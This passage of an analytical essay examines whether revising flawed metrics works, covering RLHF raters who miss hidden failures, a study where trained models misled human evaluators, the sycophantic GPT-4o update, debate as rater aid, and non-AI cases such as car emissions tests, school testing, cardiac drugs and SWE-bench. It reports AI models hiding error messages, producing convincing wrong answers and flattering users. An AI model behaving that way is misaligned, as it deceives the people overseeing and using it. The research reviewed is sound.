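A developer who knows what raters can see, and what they infer from it, can build this into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them. The adjusted version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback was not enough to identify the best behaviour. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases,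 which is consistent with the rater placing a high value on hidden error messages.

A more practical remedy is probably to let raters see everything some of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements based on full information, which are harder to obtain, with easier ones based on partial information. In the example, someone could inspect the machine now and then. If the inspections turned up many hidden failures, raters would become more suspicious of empty logs. Once they put the chance that an empty log hid a failure above five in six, the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. Refinement would then work because the feedback had improved.

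### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to see. They used models with 7 billion parameters and two tasks where they could check every answer. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for that problem (34 on average).

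The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model, which had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers meant this to imitate people, who in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

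Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task. The raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, the students had ten minutes for each program, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
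|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers barely became more correct. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain this, because the programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

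The raters' comments and the models' answers suggest how this happened. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterward the inventions were more plausible and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, whereas the earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

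Later work makes this result hard to interpret. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports what they consider major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that around 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it didn't give the reward model the passage at all. As a result, neither the reward model nor the model being trained could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, and persuasion was almost the only way left to score higher. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

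Their detailed account describes retrying one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. They also tried the newer model with the old restrictions. It learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original effect may also have depended on the model. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

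*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The team had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

Both sides may be right. After the training, people with only a few minutes to check answers approved more wrong ones, and the critique doesn't change that result. But if the reward scores right answers above wrong ones, a model that can find the right answer will often score highest by giving it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, and better evidence about tasks where the reward scores plausible wrong answers as highly as true ones, which are the tasks that worry people who doubt refinement.

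### Giving the raters help

AI might help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having people fact-check AI-written text. An AI assistant made the raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The researchers also found that combining human and AI ratings, based on the AI's confidence, worked better than using either alone.

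Raters can disagree with the assistant if they read the evidence themselves. If they copy its verdict instead, they add no independent information, and the assistant's errors pass into the feedback.

Debate is a more ambitious kind of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from non-experts about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again.

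About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also be wrong about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the participant could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Carro and colleagues treat the single adviser as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF.

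The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the rise provides no statistical evidence of a real effect.

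AI judges would be cheaper than people, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a likely reason for such mixed results. It tested debates in which one AI model proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. On a set of programming problems, two pairings of models showed no measurable gain. One-sided explanations from the proposer made judges accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones.

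Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters against the judges, so their result doesn't show what happens under optimisation. They describe two studies that test this more directly. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Debate therefore seems to make feedback harder to exploit, but not safe to optimise against indefinitely.

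### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired raters, gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products. The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

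OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

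Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of other users. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

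The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem. They relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that learned to please users would do well in both the training and the tests. The expert testers provided a more independent check because they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

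OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the first public explanation, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

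Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes go further than correcting the reward because they let people overrule the metrics using judgements they haven't quantified, which would probably have stopped this update.

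### Whether people find faults in time

OpenAI completely withdrew the update about five days after it began releasing it, which is a point in favour of correcting metrics while they are in use. But the fault was unusually easy to find. Anyone who read a few replies could see the flattery, and OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could also bring back the old model within a day, although it could not undo anything people had done on the new model's advice.

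Most faults are less conspicuous. If people notice a fault in a share *q* of the cases where it occurs, and each case is independent, it will on average occur

$$\frac{1}{q}$$

times before someone has noticed it once. A fault that people notice one time in a thousand will therefore occur about a thousand times. Releasing the system to more people makes those thousand cases happen sooner, but it doesn't make them fewer. That may be acceptable for flattery, but not for a fault that could do permanent damage the first time.

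Refinement can also lower *q*. Wentworth worries that training removes the faults people notice and leaves the others. If ten rounds each halved the chance that people notice a remaining fault, it would fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Better tests, inspections and assistance for raters make faults easier to find, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger.

OpenAI's two failures of July 2026 show that the harm from a fault also depends on what the system can reach before anyone notices it. The model built for very long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, but the agents that got into Hugging Face's systems harmed an outsider that had not agreed to take part. This is evidence that developers can't rely on early errors staying small.

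A record of faults that people found and fixed also makes detection look better than it is, because it omits the faults nobody has noticed. Developers often check for problems by reading a sample of a model's answers. Wen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because the same convincing mistakes can mislead developers too.

Planting known faults gives a better estimate, but planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a tool meant to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used it on a model they had trained to write flawed code in response to a hidden trigger, and it rated a bad output as more suspect than a good one 99.3% of the time. On programs from Wen's RLHF training, it did little better than chance, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve it. That training is disputed, so it is uncertain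 how natural those faults were, but nobody had set out to plant them.

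## What happened when regulators, schools, drug trials and websites revised their metrics

Planting faults is one way to estimate what people miss. Another is to compare the results of metrics that people revised under real pressure with an independent yardstick. Thermometer makers also had independent checks, but in most of the cases below, unlike theirs, somebody gained from a good score.

### Car emissions in Europe

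Since 2009 the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. The goal is lower emissions on the road, but the limits apply to laboratory test results. Emissions on the road can be calculated from fuel use, because burning a litre of petrol always produces about 2.3 kg of CO2. Drivers record their mileage and fuel use on a German website, Spritmonitor.de, and since 2021 new cars with combustion engines have had to carry meters that log both.

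The first test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more, according to *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). The limits still had some effect, as estimated emissions on the road fell by 12% between 2009 and 2020, compared with a 26% fall in official emissions.

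*From Laboratory to Road* (2015), an earlier ICCT study, attributed more than half of the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel use to flexibility in how manufacturers could run the test. It attributed about a tenth to technologies such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving. A stricter procedure can remove the flexibility, but correcting the exaggerated savings requires a test that resembles ordinary driving.

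The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that the council's researchers expected the new test to halve the gap but warned that loopholes in it could let the gap grow again. The gap did halve, and it later grew again.

| Year of registration | Test | Gap in drivers' records | Gap in on-board data |
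|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | |
| 2016 | NEDC | 37% | |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% |
| 2022 | WLTP | 11–12% | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% |

Both figures are for cars registered in 2018, so the fall in the gap from 30% to 8%, a reduction of about three-quarters, comes almost entirely from the new test. The figures exclude plug-in hybrids, and an earlier ICCT press release gave 33% for the NEDC in 2018.

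The table's two columns measure different drivers, so the difference between 8% and 19% is not a rise over time. Spritmonitor.de mostly covers private cars, while companies buy around 60% of new cars in Europe, and earlier research found gaps about 8 points larger for company cars. In the drivers' records, the gap grew by about 4 points in five years and then levelled off in 2024. The on-board gap grew by 1.5 points in two years.

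The carmakers' trade association, ACEA, disputed the trend in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. It objected that the drivers' records were not fully representative and that the official on-board data didn't yet go back far enough. The first objection is partly fair, since the ICCT has lowered its estimate for 2022 from 14% in its earlier study to 11–12%. But the on-board data, which cover nearly 8 million cars, show a larger gap than the drivers' records and a similar rise.

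The early on-board data also had sampling problems. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) put the gap for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 at 21.2%, but it used data from only about 7% of that year's cars, and these were heavier than average. With data on about 42% of that year's cars, Díaz and colleagues got 18%. The figure for 2023 still depends on a small sample and would be 22.9% without their adjustment for the mix of cars in it.

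Some gap was part of the plan. The Commission had assumed that WLTP results would be 21% higher than NEDC results for the same car. If a car emits 40% more on the road than in the old test, its gap under the new one is

$$\frac{1.40}{1.21} - 1 \approx 16\%.$$

The gap varies between manufacturers, averaging 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat, so the official figures don't reliably show which cars emit less. A constant gap of 16% would do little harm, because regulators could set a lower limit to allow for it.

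The 8% gap in 2018 may also have been artificially small. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, claimed that carmakers planned to inflate their early WLTP results because the limits for 2025 would be set relative to them. If they did, part of the later widening came from carmakers no longer inflating their results. That would be a fault in how regulators used the test, which a better driving cycle would not have fixed.

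Official emissions from all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, compared with an estimated 15% on the road. Without battery-electric cars, the falls were 16% and 1%. The earlier ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024) found a similar pattern over a longer period. From 2009 to 2022, official emissions from cars with engines fell by 19.5%, adjusted for the change of test, and emissions on the road by 5.8%. The limits therefore worked best through battery cars, which emit nothing from the tailpipe in the laboratory or on the road. (The metric leaves out emissions from generating their electricity.)

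### The assumption about plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids can run on a battery or an engine, so their official emissions depend on how far regulators expect people to drive on electricity. This expected share is called the utility factor. If *u* is the utility factor and *E* is what the car emits per kilometre on its engine, then roughly

$$\text{official emissions} = (1-u)E.$$

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre when running on its engine, and regulators assume it drives 80% of its distance on electricity. Its official figure is then 30 grams per kilometre. If the owner rarely charges the car and drives only 10% of the distance on electricity, it emits 135 grams, 350% more than the official figure. A bigger battery might raise the assumed electric share to 90% and halve the official figure to 15 grams, even if the owner charges the car no more often.

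Díaz and colleagues put the gap between official and on-road figures for plug-in hybrids at 265% for cars registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023. According to Ariadne (2025), a German research project, official fuel use for petrol plug-ins fell by about a quarter over those years, from 1.7 to 1.25 litres per 100 km, while fuel use on the road rose slightly, to just over 6 litres.

The latest data extend the trend. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, now has usable records from 9.9 million vehicles registered between 2021 and 2024. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* uses them to calculate that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emit 24 grams per kilometre in the test and 145 on the road, only 14% less than conventional cars emit.

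Regulators had already decided to correct the utility factor in two steps. The formula contains a distance in kilometres, and raising it lowers the share of electric driving that regulators assume for a given battery range. The Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, estimates what each version does to the gap:

| Rule | Distance in the formula | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | over 300% |
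| 2025–2026 | 2,200 km | about 100% |
| From 2027 | 4,260 km | about 40% |
| Fitted to real driving | 7,200 km | about 20% |

Ariadne also considers the 2025 version too optimistic and the 2027 version about right. Nobody has yet checked these estimates against on-road data, because the available records only cover cars registered up to 2024.

The second step may be delayed. Carmakers lobbied to cancel it, according to T&E. Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the Commission has proposed delaying it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* describes a similar plan from three European Parliament committees. The committees would keep the current method for plug-ins made in the EU until the end of 2029, then update it annually using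 real driving data. Neither proposal is final.

Regulators here could see the error, knew roughly how large it was and had written the correction, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that the optimiser doesn't obstruct updates was not met. Yearly updates would be an improvement if they happen, because if the gap widened, the next year's formula would take that into account. They would also give carmakers a reason to influence the on-board data, which would then be less independent than they are now. But a meter that records fuel over a car's whole life is probably much harder to game than a laboratory test.

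### School tests and a second test

Schools are the clearest case of a gap that closed and then reopened. Daniel Koretz, an American researcher on educational testing, has compared scores on tests that have consequences for schools with scores on a second test of the same material that has none.

A test covers only a sample of a subject. Suppose a course teaches 100 skills, the test covers the same 20 every year, and students know 12 of those 20 and 48 of the other 80. If teachers then concentrate on the tested skills, students might know 18 of them but only 40 of the rest. Their score would rise from 60% to 90%, while the total number of skills they know would fall from 60 to 58.

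*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined a large urban school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district introduced the new test, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, whose scores were about half a school year lower than the district's had been when it last used that test.

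The students did well on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for. If they had simply learned more mathematics, they should have done well on both tests. Changing the test exposed the score inflation, but the pressure on teachers stayed the same, so the inflation came back.

Kentucky tried a more ambitious revision in the early 1990s. Its new state test relied heavily on written answers, which reformers hoped would make teaching to the test worthwhile, and the state rewarded or sanctioned schools based on their results. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared gains on this test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students and has no consequences for their schools. The gains below are in standard deviations.

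| Subject and period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | about 0.75 | none |
| Grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Only about a quarter of the state test's gain in mathematics appeared on NAEP, and none of the gain in reading did. The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so some of the difference could be real learning that NAEP didn't measure. That seems unlikely to explain most of the difference, because officials had drawn on NAEP's framework when they designed the state test.

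Pressure to raise scores on an imperfect test can still help students. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) studied a federal law that required every state to test its pupils and act on the results, comparing states where this was new with states that already had such a system. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no improvement in reading. A school system could reasonably accept some inflation in its state test scores in return for a gain like that, provided it measured the gain on a separate test such as NAEP.

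*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes building such a check into the test itself. Each test would mix the usual questions with some that teachers can't predict from past papers. If students improved much more on the predictable questions, officials would know that the scores were inflated and roughly by how much. The district's gap reopened because teachers had a fixed sample to aim at, and this design would remove it. The design would stop working if the new questions became predictable too.

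### A fault at Bing that looked like success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a software fault gave one group of users very poor search results. In that group, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Both figures mattered to Bing, which wanted a larger share of all searches and more income. Users searched more because their first attempts had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. The team knew that the results were faulty, so in this case it could tell that the metric had failed without an outside measurement of quality.

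To find a better one, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into its parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

A session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change. More sessions per user is a good sign, because it suggests that people choose to come back. But people who find what they want can stop searching, so more queries per session is often a bad sign.

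Suppose a typical user has 10 search sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. A fault that worsens the results and raises queries per session to 2.2 would raise the total to 22. If users got tired of the bad results and came back only 8 times, the total would fall to 17.6, but a short experiment might end before that happened. A real improvement could also lower the total. If users got answers faster and returned more often, with 1.8 queries in each of 10.5 sessions, the total would fall to 18.9.

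Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the main measure of success. They also warned against judging changes by revenue per user without some constraint, such as a limit on the space for advertisements. With the new metric, a fault that made people repeat their searches would no longer count as an improvement. However, sessions per user is a noisier measure. It hardly moves in most experiments, and the team found that running an experiment for longer did little to narrow the margin of error.

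The paper justifies the new metric by reasoning about what users do, but doesn't check whether search results improved after the change. Google has better evidence on long-run effects. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) showed two groups of users different amounts of advertising for several weeks, then showed both groups the same advertisements. Users who had seen more or worse advertisements had learned to click on them less. Google halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches once it counted this loss. The revision worked because Google had directly measured the delayed harm, which the short experiments left out.

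### What YouTube recommends

YouTube has revised the metric behind its recommendations several times. At first it tried to increase views, which rewarded misleading titles and pictures because a click counted even if the viewer left at once. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people watched for longer. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, writes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. If YouTube had still been judging its recommendations by views alone, that drop would have been a reason to reverse the change.

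Watch time doesn't show whether people think they spent the time well. YouTube therefore started asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted time spent on highly rated videos as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would give. This model works very much like a reward model. Because YouTube optimises its recommendations for the survey ratings, those ratings are no longer an independent measure of satisfaction.

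A video can satisfy its viewers and still misinform them. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or mislead people in harmful ways. By the end of that year it said that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) independently tracked how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos. For about 15 months they collected the videos recommended next to those of more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and they trained a program to estimate which of them promoted conspiracy theories. Recommendations of such videos had fallen by about 70% by the spring of 2019, but then rose again, ending about 40% below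 their starting level.

The revision helped a lot, but much of the improvement didn't last. However, the researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so the results may not match what people with a viewing history saw. Their program also made mistakes, and a change in the kinds of conspiracy video could have affected how many it detected.

Later studies used real viewing histories. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) followed the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group, most of whom already held resentful views about race or gender, accounted for nearly all viewing of extremist channels. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who weren't already watching similar ones. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual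 bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts that copied real users' histories and then only followed recommendations. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' own choices did.

These results are reassuring about what YouTube recommended after 2019, but neither study has comparable data from before the revision, so we can't tell how much the revision contributed. The studies also measure political extremity, and viewers may regret their time on YouTube for other reasons.

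YouTube viewers can object to a recommendation, but this feedback has a limited effect. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) analysed recommendations shown to more than 20,000 volunteers. The most effective button, which asks YouTube not to recommend a channel, prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations similar to the rejected video, while the dislike button prevented 12%.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

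In medicine, a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they often have extra heartbeats, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The target was survival, and the metric was the number of extra beats on a recording.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. The investigators chose the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine because they had suppressed extra heartbeats well in a pilot study. They first gave the drugs to patients who had frequent extra beats after a heart attack. Most of these patients continued to the next stage, which required their extra beats to fall by at least 80%. The investigators then randomly assigned those who continued to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. The comparison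 therefore included only patients for whom the treatment had succeeded by the metric.

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs over an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
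| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The extra beats had been a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs could also set off a different and fatal rhythm, an effect that a recording of extra beats didn't capture.

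The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 1989 and continued with moricizine, in patients with weaker hearts. They changed the drug and the patients but kept the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it. The investigators stopped that part early too.

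Doctors could not have discovered the problem by watching their own patients. Some people die after a heart attack whatever they take, so each death on the drugs looked like a death from the disease. Only a randomised comparison with death as the outcome could separate deaths caused by the drugs from deaths caused by the disease. This comparison was independent of the metric, and it changed practice because doctors stopped using the metric for this purpose instead of adjusting it.

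Researchers have since developed stricter ways to validate a surrogate. Ross Prentice, a statistician, had proposed a demanding one in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate}, \text{treatment}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate}).$$

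The heart drugs fail this test, because they affected survival by a route that bypassed the extra beats.

A single trial can rarely establish that the condition holds. *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) therefore compares many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. This differs from asking whether patients with better surrogate results live longer, as patients with fewer extra beats did.

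Many surrogates in use do badly by this standard. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) collected 65 such comparisons for cancer treatments. The correlation between the effect on the surrogate and the effect on survival was 0.7 or less in 34 of them and 0.85 or more in only 15.

A surrogate validated for one kind of drug may not be valid for another. Lowering "bad" cholesterol with statins prevents heart attacks, and people with more "good" cholesterol have fewer of them. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of a drug that raised good cholesterol by 72% and lowered bad cholesterol by 25%. Among about 15,000 patients, 93 died on the drug and 59 without it. The trial revealed the problem before the drug reached the market,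 so the later practice of checking outcomes worked even though the surrogate had failed again.

American regulators still approve some drugs based on a surrogate measure, so that seriously ill patients don't have to wait years for survival data, and can require a further trial to confirm the benefit. Since a 2022 change in the law, they can require that trial to be under way before approval. *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) shows why these trials matter. Of 36 approvals based on a surrogate between 2008 and 2012, later trials had found longer survival for 5 and no improvement for 18. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 13 several years after approval.

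### The answers side by side

The gaps below are in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable from row to row.

| Case | Target | Gap before revision | What people revised | Did the gap close? | Did it reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel cars | Lower CO2 on the road | 30% in 2018 | The laboratory test | Mostly, to 8% | Slightly, to 12% by 2023 in the same records |
| Plug-in hybrids | Lower CO2 on the road | 401% in 2023 | The assumed share of electric driving | Not yet known | The next correction may be delayed to 2030 |
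| Urban school district | Knowledge of mathematics | About half a school year | The test | Yes, at first | Yes, within four years |
| Kentucky schools | Knowledge of reading and mathematics | Not measured for the earlier test | The style of test | No, at most about a quarter of the gains carried over | It opened within two years |
| Bing | Useful search results | Queries rose 10% as results got worse | Sessions per user replaced queries | For this fault, by reasoning | Not measured |
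| YouTube | Satisfying videos that don't mislead | No agreed measure | Views, then watch time, then surveys and demotion | Partly, with conspiracy recommendations down about 70% | Partly, to about 40% below the start |
| Heart drugs | Survival | Deaths rose from 3.5% to 8.3% as rhythm improved | Deaths replaced extra beats as the test of success | Yes, for these drugs | Other surrogates have failed since |

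## What happened when AI benchmarks were revised

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is a metric for an ability, such as programming or mathematics. AI developers have good reason to optimise for it because they use benchmark scores to advertise new models.

People revise benchmarks for three reasons. Some tasks may be faulty, so that right answers fail or wrong ones pass. Models may exploit the test, for instance by recalling published solutions, and gain points without having the ability. Or scores may get so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. A harder test solves the third problem, but this has no bearing on whether refinement approaches the intended goal, since a test that every model passes may have measured the ability well. Faults and exploitation do bear on that question, because they make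 the score a less accurate measure of the ability. In practice the reasons overlap, because people often look for faults only once scores have stopped rising.

If a share *b* of the tasks is faulty, and a model passes a share *a* of the sound tasks and a share *g* of the faulty ones, its score is

$$S = (1-b)a + bg.$$

If 30% of a test's tasks are faulty, two models that solve 90% and 80% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones will score 63% and 56%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still comes first. If the weaker model has memorised the expected answers to half of the faulty tasks, it scores 71% and overtakes the other. Faults do little harm to comparisons when they affect every model equally, but they can reverse a ranking when only some models can exploit them.

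### Software tasks

SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests, including those the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, and some reports were too vague to show what the tests required.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and published a filtered set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon treated it as a standard measure. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

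OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests worked only if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

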